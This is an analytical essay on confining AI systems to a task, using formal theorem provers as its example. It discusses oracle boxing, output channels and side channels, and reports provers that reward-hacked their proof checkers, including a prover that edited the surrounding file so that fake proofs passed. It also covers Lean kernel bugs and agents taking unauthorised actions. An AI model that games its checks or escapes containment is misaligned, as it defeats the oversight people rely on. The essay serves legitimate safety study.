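# Defining an AI task domain by action interface, training data or world-model content

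## Three ways to confine an AI system to a task

The task domain of an AI system is the set of problems its designers want it to work on, together with the limits that keep it to those problems. Designers can place these limits on the system's action interface (what it can output and through which channels), its training data (what it learns from), or its world model (the internal representation it uses to predict or plan). A phrase such as "an AI that only does mathematics" therefore covers several kinds of system, though discussions of AI safety often treat them as one. A claim that holds for one kind can fail for the others.

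Formal theorem proving makes a useful running example, because the task has an exact definition and its subject matter contains no people.

### A theorem prover and its parts

A formal theorem prover receives a mathematical statement written in a computer language, searches for a proof, and outputs a candidate. A second program, the proof checker, accepts or rejects it. Many provers use Lean, a programming language built for this purpose. In Lean, a proposition is a type and a proof is an object of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the object has the right type (*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, 2026). A small trusted program called the kernel performs this check.

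Provers usually write tactics, short commands that transform the list of open goals, and Lean assembles the proof object from them. In a minimal example from the same work, a and b are natural numbers, the hypothesis h states that a = b, and the goal is b = a. The tactic `exact h.symm` reverses the equality to close the goal, and the kernel checks the result.

Kripner and Straka (2026) describe a small prover of this kind in *NanoProof* and have released its data, code and weights. The prover takes the list of open goals as input and outputs a tactic. Lean executes the tactic and returns any remaining goals. When a tactic splits a goal into several, as induction does with the base case and the inductive step, the search pursues each one separately. One neural network both proposes tactics and estimates how much of the proof remains, which guides the choice of branch to expand next. The search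 ends when every branch has closed. The system then receives a reward of −d, where d is the depth of the finished proof tree, so shorter proofs receive a higher reward. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) uses a simpler signal, based mainly on whether a whole proof compiles. In both cases, a program assigns the reward without a person grading the proofs.

NanoProof's network first learns from 10 billion tokens (word fragments) of text about mathematics and code, then from about 258,000 proof steps taken from Mathlib, Lean's human-written library. It then tries to prove 96,967 statements, most of which software had translated into Lean from ordinary mathematical language, and learns from the proofs it finds. A program checks its proofs, but NanoProof is not a pure theorem prover, because such a system would also be trained only on formal mathematics and without human-written text.

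The world model is harder to identify. Kripner and Straka use the term for a task that some other provers must do internally. A system that writes a whole proof without feedback along the way must compute how each step changes the open goals. In NanoProof, Lean computes those changes. This leaves the network with its forecast of the remaining proof depth and anything else its weights retain from the training text.

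The three boundaries apply at different points in this system. An action interface sits between the network and everything outside it, and lets the network send only tactics to Lean and finished proofs to the user. A data boundary applies during training and limits which texts and rewards can shape the weights. A content boundary applies within the weights, to what they encode about the world.

NanoProof is a modest prover by the standards of its field. Given 16 attempts at each problem, it solves 50.8% of the test half of MiniF2F, a collection of olympiad and undergraduate problems. Its makers say it does not reach the level of PutnamBench, which draws on a harder undergraduate competition. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists several provers on the PutnamBench leaderboard with all 672 problems reported solved in August and September 2026. Kripner and Straka note that the stronger provers with public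 weights start from large language models already trained on broad text. Capable provers therefore usually lack a tight data boundary.

### The boundaries defined

Let O be everything a system could emit over any channel leading out of it, and let A be a permitted subset of O. The action interface holds if every output is in A and leaves by its assigned channel. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) gives a working example of such a set. It counts a Lean file as a solution only if the file compiles, keeps the theorem exactly as posed, has no placeholders for missing steps, and uses no axioms beyond three standard ones. A program can test all of this, which is the main practical attraction of the approach. The test covers the form of an output, but not what a reader does with the proof afterwards.

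For the data boundary, let D be a set of permitted distributions, each consisting of a source and the frequency with which it yields each of its examples. The boundary holds if every example and every reward that changes the weights comes from a distribution in D. The definition includes rewards because they also carry information. In *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*, a conversation edited by Bensinger (2021), DeepMind safety researcher Rohin Shah says that feedback on results can be largely independent of people, whereas feedback on how a system reached its results will probably carry a good deal of information about the people who give it. Developers can enforce a data boundary by logging what goes into training, but the log lists sources, and a source may contain more information than its label suggests. Proposals for "STEM AI", a system that learns science and engineering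 and little about people, depend on a boundary of this type.

The content boundary needs a set R of things that the world model may represent. It holds if no part of the system carries information about anything outside R, such as what a particular person would choose. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* is an early statement of the idea. It describes an AI that does not model minds in more detail than a whitelisted class of models allows, so R may include crude models of people but not detailed ones. (Arbital was an online reference work on AI alignment, and "genie" was its word for an AI that carries out limited orders.) Almost no real system would carry zero information about things outside R, so a usable definition also has to set how much information counts as representing something. This boundary is the hardest of the three to verify because there is no list of what a neural network represents,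 whereas a checker can examine each output and an auditor can read a training log.

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* separates limits on an AI's output from limits on the content of its models. It lists oracles, which only answer questions, and behaviorist genies, which avoid modeling minds in detail, as separate types of limited AI. An oracle may still have a detailed model of the person asking, and a behaviorist genie may still operate machinery.

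### Each boundary without the others

The choice of definition matters partly because a system can stay within one boundary while crossing others. For each boundary, there is an example of such a system, either real or easy to describe.

MerLean-Prover runs on Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose language model from Anthropic, with no further training for the task. The model learned from a vast range of human writing, but only a proof that passes the checks above counts as a result. Li and colleagues report proofs of 10 of 23 theorems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam, and of all 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition. The checks confine the model less than they appear to, because they apply to the final file. During the search the model also writes plans, edits code and triggers builds, and a strict action interface would have to cover those outputs as well.

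The reverse case is a model trained only on mathematics that has access to the internet. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean prover in which the component that proposes proofs can search the web before each attempt. The prover was built with general-purpose language models, but its design also accepts a specialised Lean model in that component. If a maths-only model were used there, it would send search queries to servers that other people run, so its outputs would no longer consist of proofs alone. The pages returned would enter the model's working input, and some of them would be about people. This would not break the data boundary as defined, because the weights would not change and a limit on training data does not govern what a system reads once it is in use.

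Finally, engineers could train a model on ordinary human text, then remove all of the model's representations of people and let it send messages to anyone. Whether they could remove those representations cleanly is a hard technical question, but the case is conceptually coherent. The system would be confined by its world-model content, but not by its action interface or training data.

| System | Outputs limited | Training data limited | Contents limited |
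|---|---|---|---|
| Web-trained model whose only permitted output is a proof | yes | no | no |
| Maths-only model with internet access | no | yes | uncertain |
| Text-trained model with people removed, free to send messages | no | no | yes |

These cases rule out five of the six ways in which one boundary might imply another. Limited outputs imply neither limited data nor limited contents, limited contents imply neither limited outputs nor limited data, and limited data do not imply limited outputs. The remaining possibility is that limited data imply limited contents, so that the world model of a system trained only on mathematics would contain no people. Definitions alone cannot settle whether this is true, because it depends on how much mathematical data reveal about the people who produced them. Much of the case for the pure theorem prover as a safe design depends on this implication.

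### Human models, and why some researchers want to avoid them

The argument for keeping people out of a system's world model comes mainly from *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019). Many designs for safe advanced AI have the system learn what people want from expressions of their values, such as stated preferences, observed behaviour or approval, or from the processes that produce those expressions. Others model or imitate human thinking and behaviour for different reasons. Kumar and Garrabrant call all of these "human models". They distinguish these models from people's actual preferences, meaning what people would want on reflection. A human model captures a procedure for evaluating preferences, which is only a proxy for the preferences themselves. Their example is an accurate machine-learned model of whether a person would say yes or no to a described outcome.

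They state part of their case in terms of mutual information, a measure in bits of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. In symbols, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X to begin with and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty left once Y is known. Suppose a reviewer approves half of all the designs submitted, so that each verdict carries one bit of uncertainty, and compare two values that an AI system might store:

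- a value that always matches the verdict: 1 − 0 = 1 bit
- a value set by an unrelated coin toss: 1 − 1 = 0 bits

A value that matches the verdict nine times out of ten carries about 0.53 bits of information about the verdict. Human modelling is therefore a matter of degree, and Shah proposed thinking of it as a scale from 0 to 10 in the 2021 conversation.

The first reason Kumar and Garrabrant gave in 2019 for avoiding human models concerns audits. In their example, an AI system designs a city's mass transit network, and its designers test it on invented city data and find that the plans look good. If the system worked without a human model, this is decent evidence that the plans are good. If it used one, it may have optimised partly for what people approve of, which makes the designers' approval weaker evidence. They compare this to a student who prepares from past exam papers instead of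 the material, whose marks become a weaker guide to knowledge as they rise. Avoiding human models does not remove the problem completely, because designers who reject odd-looking results and rebuild the system will, over many rounds, select for results that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts between versions of a system, not within each run.

Mutual information is a slightly imprecise measure here. A prover with no human model will still produce proofs that competent mathematicians approve of, because the proofs are valid and mathematicians can recognise validity. Its outputs and their verdicts therefore share information, which is harmless. The worry is about what the outputs reflect about the judge once the quality of the work is held fixed. This applies to mechanical judges as well. Kripner and Straka found that Lean REPL, the program through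 which their prover interacts with Lean, had accepted some invalid proofs, and they now verify every proof separately as standalone Lean code. A prover trained against a faulty checker could learn to exploit the fault without any notion of a person.

Kumar and Garrabrant's next reason is that modelling people is close to manipulating them. A system that understands what mistakes people make and what they overlook can more easily hide its activity, get past security and steer an operator's decisions. By 2021, Garrabrant was most concerned that modelling and manipulation are hard to tell apart by inspection. He argued that observers might one day learn to distinguish a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people, but he had little hope that they could distinguish a system that models people for legitimate ends from one that models them in order to manipulate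 them. Shah agreed on the direction but was more optimistic about oversight. In his summary of the exchange, he gave the main counterargument that supervising a system's reasoning will teach it about people, so a ban on human models gives up a kind of supervision that could make the system much safer.

The third reason is bugs. Developers may implement a sound design badly, and the faulty system's behaviour will still depend on what it knows. In Kumar and Garrabrant's toy case, a bug reverses the sign of the objective. A system that pursues the opposite of solving puzzles seems preferable to one that pursues the opposite of what people value. If a system encodes human values and acts on them, outsiders can also threaten what it values. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the very worst outcomes depend on information that only a human model supplies. More speculatively, they worry that a detailed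 model of a person might be able to suffer and might behave as an agent in its own right, though they expect the added risk from such agents to be small.

All of this is argument rather than experiment, and Kumar and Garrabrant say they do not mean it to be decisive. They also concede that even abstract puzzles contain some information about their designers, which bears directly on theorem proving.

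### Affecting people, knowing about people, gaining from it

Debates about confined AI often conflate three questions: whether a system can affect people, whether it has knowledge of them, and whether it would benefit from that knowledge.

Any useful prover affects people, since somebody reads or relies on its proofs. The action interface determines how many ways it can affect them and how much it can do through each. MerLean-Prover can act on the outside world only in limited ways, but its underlying model contains a lot of knowledge about people. A maths-only model with web access could do more but would have much less of that knowledge, so any harm it did would more likely be accidental than tailored to a particular victim.

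What a system knows depends on its training, what it reads in use, and anything engineers have removed. Kumar and Garrabrant's reasons mostly concern this knowledge. When their 2021 conversation turned to whether certain training methods create an incentive to model people, Garrabrant called the word "incentive" distracting because he was concerned with whether the system models people at all.

Gain is the difference between the best score a system could reach on its objective with information about people and the best it could reach without it. Shah held that the task a system performs, more than the source of its feedback, determines how much it models humans. If so, gain would be a fair guide to what the system knows about people. It is only a guide, because the objective can change during training while the weights carry over. NanoProof's network first learns to predict text about mathematics,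 and information about how mathematicians write can improve its score. Later, the reward depends on proof depth alone. Whether information about people could still raise that score is open to argument, but even if it could not, the network would still have whatever it had already learned about them from the text.

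## Limiting what the system can do: the action interface

An action interface needs a filter to enforce its set A of permitted outputs. The filter is a program on the system's only output channel that passes on each candidate output if it belongs to A and otherwise sends a fixed default such as "not found". People outside then receive either a member of A or the default, regardless of the system's knowledge or goals. This is the main attraction of the approach, since nobody has to give the system the right goals first.

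The guarantee depends on three conditions that the definition assumes: the filter recognises members of A correctly, no physical path bypasses the filter, and the operators do not change A.

### From an oracle to a single verdict

The best-known design of this kind is the oracle, which only answers questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, see no strong reason to think that AI will stop at human-level intelligence, and they worry that a superintelligent system with flawed goals could shape the future according to those goals. They find that even confining a system to answers, which removes its other means of acting, presents considerable challenges, and they analyse and criticise various methods of control. Part of the difficulty comes from the definition, because if A contains every possible answer to every question, it contains almost any text a person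 could read, including arguments, instructions and computer code.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shrinks A much further in Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*. The piece is a partly outlined dialogue in which Alice proposes restrictions and Bob looks for ways around them.

Alice first proposes a question-answering computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link for its answers. Bob replies that the radio waves leaving the chamber depend on the currents in the computer's transistors, so the system might send signals that nobody planned for. Alice then proposes running it inside three layers of simulation and telling it nothing about its hardware. Bob points out that it could manipulate the person reading the answers. Even if the designers also withhold all information about people, he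 says, it may still deduce a great deal from its own code.

Alice therefore limits the answers to a few bits. Bob objects that the timing of an answer can also carry information, so she fixes the timing. She would then ask which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI. The answer takes one bit, but the people asking cannot check it. A system with bad goals could choose the policy that makes it easier for a hostile AI to gain control later.

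Her last design removes the need to trust the answer. The operators choose a theorem in advance, and the system searches for a proof in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard list of axioms sufficient for most of ordinary mathematics. Nobody reads the candidate proof, which goes to a verifier that outputs 0 or 1 and is then destroyed with thermite. A 1 means that the theorem has a proof, regardless of why the system produced it, while a 0 means only that the system did not supply one.

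Bob agrees that this design might work, but he considers it useless for protecting the world from dangerous AI. MIRI rarely knows which theorem it wants to prove, because most of its work is thinking up the theorems. He guesses that such a box would have put certain fields of mathematics decades ahead and MIRI's field ahead by perhaps a week or a month. His complaint depends on his standard of usefulness, since a mathematician who wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis follows from ZF would find the same box extremely useful.

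### Counting the bits

These designs differ in how much information the system can send. A message chosen from N possible messages carries at most log₂ N bits. If a prover sends a proof of 10,000 characters, each from an alphabet of 64 symbols, each character carries at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits, so the proof carries at most 60,000 bits. If the prover can send only a verdict of "proved" or "not found", each query yields at most one bit, and a thousand queries yield at most 1,000 bits.

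These are upper limits, because most texts of 10,000 characters are not proofs and the filter blocks them. The filter still leaves the system considerable freedom, because one theorem has many valid proofs that differ in their names, comments, order and choice of intermediate results. If a proof contains 100 names and the system can pick each from a list of 1,000, the names alone can carry 100 × log₂ 1,000, or about 997 bits, nearly as much as a thousand verdicts. Operators could strip the comments and rename everything by a fixed rule before anyone reads the proof, but the system could still convey information through its choice of argument.

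A verdict can also carry less than one bit. If the operators are already 90% confident that the search will succeed, the verdict gives them about 0.47 bits on average. A sound checker further limits the system's freedom, because the system can withhold a proof it has found but cannot get "proved" for a statement that has no proof.

The limit of one bit applies only if the operators control everything else about the reply. Suppose the system has an hour and "proved" appears in the same second that it submits the proof. The reply can then be "proved" at any of 3,600 seconds or "not found" at the end, so it can carry log₂ 3,601, or about 11.8 bits. If the operators release every verdict at the end of the hour, the limit returns to one bit. A visible refusal or crash would add a third possible reply and raise the limit to about 1.58 bits.

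| Output per query | Most it can carry | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer of 10,000 characters | 60,000 bits | the answer itself |
| Checked proof of 10,000 characters | under 60,000 bits | the checker, and their own judgement in using the proof |
| Choice between two policies | 1 bit | the system's choice |
| "Proved" or "not found", at a fixed time | 1 bit | the checker |

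A limit on each query must be paired with a limit on the number of queries. A comment beneath the dialogue compares the provability oracle to a satisfiability solver, which determines whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. A user who gets only yes-or-no answers can still find a solution by asking whether one exists that starts with 1, setting the first digit to 1 or 0 accordingly, and repeating this for each remaining digit. The same method could recover a 60,000-bit proof in roughly 60,000 queries.

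The calculation bounds the system's influence through the channel. For a given question and reader, a system with N possible messages can bring about at most N different courses of events by its choice of message. With a verdict there are two, and the operators can decide beforehand what to do in each case. The calculation doesn't limit the stakes, since one bit can decide between two policies for the whole world. It also doesn't limit what the system knows or computes. The same verdict could come from a lookup table or from a machine that models every living mathematician in detail. Kumar and Garrabrant's concern that a detailed model of a person might suffer would apply to that machine however little it was allowed to output.

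### Readers act on the output

A mathematician who sees "proved" may stop looking for a counterexample, and an engineer may install software because its proof of correctness passed. No interface can remove these effects without making the prover useless.

They are easier to foresee when people choose the statements. In the dialogue, Alice tries to rescue the provability oracle by letting it suggest theorems, such as theorems about the design of future AI systems. Bob answers that this restores a rich output channel. A system that proposes a framework for AI and proves something about it could hide a dangerous flaw in the framework, even if the proof is valid. The checker would confirm that the theorem follows from the axioms, and the builders might then rely on the framework for something the theorem does not cover.

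Developers already let models help write formal statements. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter prover from the Chinese company Meituan. Its developers found that some official benchmark statements may not match the mathematical problems they stand for, and replaced the mismatched ones with versions their own model had written. They had good reason to correct faulty statements, but the model that had to prove these statements had also helped decide what they were, and Lean's kernel cannot test whether a formal statement captures the problem people had in mind.

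The system's users are also a source of risk. Arbital's page on task-directed AI notes that an AI that carries out limited orders may tempt its users for as long as they use it. An action interface limits what the system can send but not who receives it.

### The computer as a physical object

Something similar to Bob's worry about radio waves happened in a laboratory experiment, except that the signals travelled into the device. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes circuits that came to use radio signals that were not part of the experimenters' design.

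Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal, with a frequency of 25 kHz. Engineers normally use capacitors for the timing, and he wanted to do without them. He used an evolutionary algorithm, which generates many designs, tests them, and recombines and varies the ones that score best. Each design connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches. The algorithm scored the behaviour of the physical circuit, with no simulation in between, according to this rule:

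- above 60 Hz: score = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)
- at 60 Hz or below: score = a

Here a is the average strength of the output signal, f is its average frequency over 20 samples, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies in those samples, f_target is 25 kHz, and k is a constant. The ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket rewards closeness to the target. The 60 Hz threshold excludes the 50 Hz hum of the British mains.

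The term a made the radio possible by giving credit for a strong signal of any kind, even noise. Layzell added it because networks of transistors almost never oscillate by chance, so his first attempts, which rewarded only oscillation, gave evolution no partial successes to select. With the added term, 10 of the 20 runs produced working oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well even though their output was weak, at 10 to 50 millivolts, and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, which stayed steady enough during the two-millisecond test to earn a good score.

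A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input impedance high enough to draw almost no current from the faint signal. The circuits used the board's printed tracks as an aerial, connected to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms. The experimenters had supplied the transistors as working parts, with the tracks and switches to connect them, but the scoring rule did not restrict the parts to those roles.

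Other circuits had equally odd dependencies. One group worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because current flowed to ground through the instrument. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a neighbouring workbench. Layzell simulated a successful oscillator with all the stray capacitance he expected to find in it, but the simulated circuit did not oscillate.

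The experiment is good evidence that a list of parts and connections can omit physical effects a device depends on. It is weaker evidence about an action interface, because these circuits received signals and none evolved to send them. Bird and Layzell also name three conditions that made the result possible: the devices operated in the physical world, their parts had no fixed functions, and those parts responded to many kinds of disturbance. Ordinary digital computers meet only the first condition well, because engineers make each part settle firmly into one of two states, so small disturbances make no difference. That protection depends on how people configure the hardware. Bird and Layzell recount that Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a commercial digital chip that told two tones apart, apparently by using the chip's stray electrical properties. Training a prover changes numbers in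 memory but not the wiring, so there is much less opportunity for anything similar.

### When the checker accepts something that is not a proof

For a theorem prover, the proof checker is the filter. If the checker accepts a false proof, an output outside A passes the filter. Several cases from 2025 and 2026 show how this happens.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a Lean prover from 2025, is an early example. According to *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), its developers reported that the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version had exploited a flaw in Lean. Under certain conditions, a command for suggesting proof steps could leave a gap in a proof without triggering the usual warning. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) traces at least three claimed solutions to this flaw, one on MiniF2F and two on PutnamBench. Lean's developers have since fixed the flaw.

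The Meituan team met the problem on a much larger scale. During reinforcement learning, in which the prover practises on problems and training strengthens whatever earns reward, the pass rate surged around the 80th step. The reward program checked whether the file compiled and whether the target theorem was unchanged. The prover could edit everything around the theorem, including commands and supporting definitions, and it had learned to pass by making such edits without proving the theorem. Wang and colleagues wrote a parser that checks the structure of the whole file for cheating, added it to the reward, and resumed training from step 80. They compared the two resulting models on 1,024 training problems.

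| Cumulative check | Passes, faulty reward | Passes, repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| File compiles | 1,003 | 715 |
| Target theorem also unchanged | 999 | 702 |
| Parser also finds no cheating | 286 | 499 |

The parser classified 713 of the 999 proofs that the old checks accepted from the first model (about 71%) as fakes. The repaired reward produced far more genuine proofs, even though the headline pass rate fell, but 203 of the second model's outputs still passed the old checks and failed the new one.

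Those failures occurred in the programs around Lean's kernel, but in July 2026 people also found flaws in the kernel itself. Lean's release note of 22 July describes a bug that Patrick Hulin discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The bug could make the kernel accept a proof of False, from which any statement follows. The exploit worked only if a malicious metaprogram ran in the same process as the kernel. A metaprogram is code inside the submitted file that Lean runs while processing the file. The bug did not affect comparator, a separate tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

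Lean's release note of 28 July 2026 concerns a bug that did get past comparator. Ramana Kumar had discovered the bug and used it in a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whether a simple arithmetical rule takes every positive whole number to 1. The false proof passed both Lean and nanoda, an independent checker, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* The *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* attributes this to two unrelated bugs, one in each program. The nanoda bug had already been fixed, but the proof was checked with a week-old version.

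This limits what a second checker can add. If two checkers each wrongly accept one random bad proof in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will accept about one in a million. That rate doesn't apply to a proof that someone has designed to exploit a known flaw in each checker. Independent checkers still help, because an attacker has to exploit a flaw in every one at once.

A sound kernel does not help if the reader sees the wrong verdict. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean displaying check marks beside a very short, meaningless "proof" of that theorem. The flaw was outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up text. The security company found it while using GPT-5.6 to test a code review method, and Lean's developers have patched it.

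In the July and September cases, people were looking for flaws or reviewing code. These cases show that the flaws existed and that current AI models can help find them, but unlike the Meituan case, they are not evidence that provers in training had been using those flaws. In December 2025, Jason Rute (2025) wrote on the Lean community's chat forum that AI systems had rarely exploited Lean's quirks so far, though he expected that such exploits could become more common.

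Checking has become stricter in response. According to Austin Hatfield (2026), a Lean user, comparator compares the submitted declarations with the originals and replays the proof through the kernel, which addresses changes to the statement and its definitions. Lean's AI formalization leaderboard now uses it to verify every submitted solution. Some of the bugs on Lean's list of kernel fixes also affect comparator, so Lean's developers advise people who must guard against malicious proofs to run an up-to-date version of nanoda as well. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends using patched versions of Lean, inspecting the axioms behind each proof, and including the strictest available checks in the training reward.

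A faulty checker's verdict is still limited to one bit, but the system can now obtain "proved" for a false statement, whereas with a sound checker it could only withhold "proved". Metaprograms are a wider problem, because a Lean file that contains them runs as a program on the checker's computer and may have effects besides the verdict. The ZF oracle avoids this by sending its verifier only a list of proof steps, which the verifier reads but never runs.

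### Why interfaces widen

Even if every check works, the operators can change which actions are permitted, and they have good reasons to. With a budget of 32 attempts per problem, the Meituan prover solved 4.9% of PutnamBench when it had to write whole proofs unaided, 10.4% when it could call checking tools and revise its work, and 28.9% when it first sketched a proof and then used the tools to prove each part. These tools give the prover access only to checking programs, so they add little freedom. But a developer could also cite benchmark scores to justify adding web search, which Requena and colleagues' prover already has.

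Users have similar reasons. A mathematician who receives "proved" will want to see the proof, to understand it and reuse its methods. Providing it raises the limit per query from one bit to as many as 60,000. Operators are also likely to relax requirements for human approval. In a discussion beneath Arbital's page on task-directed AI, one participant argues that a system which consults people on every medium- or long-term decision will quickly become impractical. Operators can reduce the burden by letting the system act without asking, which enlarges A again.

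General-purpose AI agents have much wider interfaces than theorem provers. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had taken unauthorised actions against outside organisations. A theorem prover that gains web access, a command line and permission to run its own code has much the same interface as those agents, even if its users still call it a theorem prover.

### Whether anything has to look for the leak

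A natural reply to all these cases is that a leak matters only if something in the system searches for it. Every computer gives off heat and faint radio signals, almost always harmlessly. A process could use these effects to influence the world only by picking out the few patterns of activity that achieve something from the vast number that do not. On this argument, a prover that searches only for proofs would not look for ways to use the radio waves around it.

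The evolved radio counts against the usual form of this reply. Neither the circuits nor the algorithm that produced them had any representation of radio, and nothing in the experiment had the goal of receiving a signal. The algorithm varied the connections and kept the designs with high scores. Some connections survived because they happened to pick up signals from nearby computers, which raised their scores. The search took place in the selection process, outside the device that ended up using the leak. The Meituan prover's loopholes arose in much the same way, through training instead of evolution, and we can explain them without supposing that the prover intended to deceive its checker.

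The reply can still hold if it covers the training process as well as the finished system. Selection will favour using a leak if doing so improves the test score and can be reached by small steps. In the radio experiment, those steps were possible because any strong signal earned credit. Flaws in a prover's checker are therefore a major concern, because they affect the reward directly, while the prover's emissions are a minor one, because a proof earns the same reward whatever radio waves the computer gives off while finding it. Changing the scoring can change which leaks matter. If developers start to reward speed measured on a real machine, properties of the hardware begin to affect the score. If they choose between versions by asking readers which proofs they like, the readers' reactions begin to affect it too.

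Deliberate search can find leaks that blind selection would probably miss. The false disproof of Collatz had to exploit gaps in two checkers at once. If a reward had required both to accept, a proof that fooled only one would have received no reward, so random variation would have had no partial success to build on. Someone who understood both programs could deliberately construct a proof that fooled both, and so could an AI system with an accurate enough model of its own checkers.

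## Limiting what the system learns from: training data

A data boundary takes effect before a system is in use, so that unwanted knowledge never forms in its weights.

Information theory gives this guarantee an exact form. Let W be the trained weights, let T be everything that went into training (the examples, the rewards and the training program), and let X be some fact about people, such as which proofs a particular reviewer would approve. If X can affect the weights only through T, then

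I(W;X) ≤ I(T;X)

Training cannot create information about X, though it can lose some. If the training data T carries no information about people, the weights carry none either, however large the network is.

The inequality is most useful when a program generates the training data. Suppose the generator and the training code total one megabyte (8 million bits), and the generator turns random numbers into 100 million practice theorems. The theorems may take up many gigabytes, but they and the code together can contain at most 8 million bits of information about people, because the random numbers contain none. With human-written text, the only comparable limit is the size of the text.

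The guarantee covers only the weights, not what the system reads in use, and developers may be wrong about what T contains.

### From rules alone to human text

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, has some of the most restricted training data of any well-known system. It starts with random weights and the rules of a board game, then learns by playing against itself. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, guided by a network that suggests moves and estimates who will win. Training adjusts the network to match the results of the search and the outcome of the game. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi without training on any human games.

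Hubert, Mehta and colleagues explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025) why this method does not transfer directly to mathematics. A board game has one starting position, and self-play can reach every other position from it. Theorem proving has no such position, so a prover needs a large and varied supply of statements to work on. The source of those statements largely determines how strictly the prover's training data can be limited.

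Minimo, which Gabriel Poesia and colleagues presented in 2024, generates its own training problems. It receives only the axioms of a field, such as arithmetic or group theory, in a formal language. Its network starts with random weights, proposes conjectures under a constraint that makes each one well formed, and guides a search for their proofs. The network learns from the proofs it finds, and learns to propose conjectures that are hard for it but still provable. Over successive rounds, the conjectures became harder, and Minimo got better at proving human-written theorems that it had not trained on. These theorems were elementary, far below olympiad level.

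### Machine-generated theorems

AlphaGeometry, a prover for plane geometry, reached olympiad level after training on theorems that a program had generated. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the generator. It first samples random constructions, such as the centroid of a triangle, to produce a set of premises P. A deduction engine then derives every statement it can from P, using geometric rules and algebra. For each conclusion N, a traceback procedure recovers G(N), the chain of steps that leads to N, and drops the premises the chain does not use. The result is a training example (P, N, G(N)), a theorem with its proof.

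A network that copied these proofs would learn only what the engine can already do. Olympiad problems often require an additional point or line that the problem does not mention, and the engine cannot add one. The generator therefore looks for premises that the proof uses but that are not needed to state the conclusion. In one generated theorem, the conclusion is that line HA is perpendicular to line BC, and the proof uses points D and E, which are not needed to construct either line. The generator moves D and E from the premises into the proof, so the network trains on a problem without those points and a solution that introduces them.

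Trinh and colleagues ran the generator on 100,000 processors for 72 hours and kept 100 million unique theorems. They trained a 151-million-parameter network from scratch on these theorems, then trained it further on the 9 million examples with additional constructions. When AlphaGeometry attempts a problem, the network proposes a construction, the engine derives everything that follows, and the two alternate until they reach the conclusion or run out of attempts.

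AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier program. Its deduction engine solved 14 alone, and only 15 when Trinh and colleagues added constructions suggested by GPT-4, then a leading general-purpose language model. In this field, a small network trained on the right synthetic data was far more useful than a large one trained on human text. The comparison is now dated because general-purpose models have improved greatly since.

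This method is hard to extend because each new field needs a formal language for its objects, a way to sample sensible premises, a fast deduction engine and a traceback procedure. Trinh and colleagues note that formal work on combinatorics, for example, was at a very early stage.

### Human-written proofs and AlphaProof

Developers can avoid building a generator by using proofs people have already written in formal languages. TacticToe, a prover from the late 2010s for the proof assistant HOL4, learned only from a library of such proofs. It recorded which tactic people had used on each goal. For a new goal, it retrieved the tactics used on similar goals and searched through combinations of them. It proved about two-thirds of the theorems in HOL4's standard library within a minute each. Its training data contained no prose, but people had chosen every theorem and every proof step in it.

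Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trains on a formal library in one of several stages. Hubert and colleagues first trained its 3-billion-parameter network to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. They then trained it on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib to imitate expert tactics and estimate how hard a goal is.

The main stage resembles AlphaZero's training. A language model based on Google's Gemini translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into many formal versions each, about 80 million statements in total. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, and Lean checked each attempt. The network learned from both proofs and disproofs, so even a mistranslated statement was useful practice. As in NanoProof, shorter proofs earned a higher reward. This stage used about 80,000 chip-days of computing, with many of Google's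 AI chips running in parallel.

For especially hard problems, AlphaProof also trains while working on them. It generates simpler, more general or otherwise related versions of the problem and practises on them with the same method. This raised its score on a held-out part of PutnamBench from 27.9%, with two chip-minutes per problem, to 56.1%, with an average of 500 chip-days per problem. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, which solved the geometry problem, it scored 28 points out of 42, equivalent to a silver medal.

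AlphaProof had help from people and text-trained models at several points. Experts translated the olympiad problems into Lean by hand. For problems that required an answer as well as a proof, Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof refuted most of the wrong ones.

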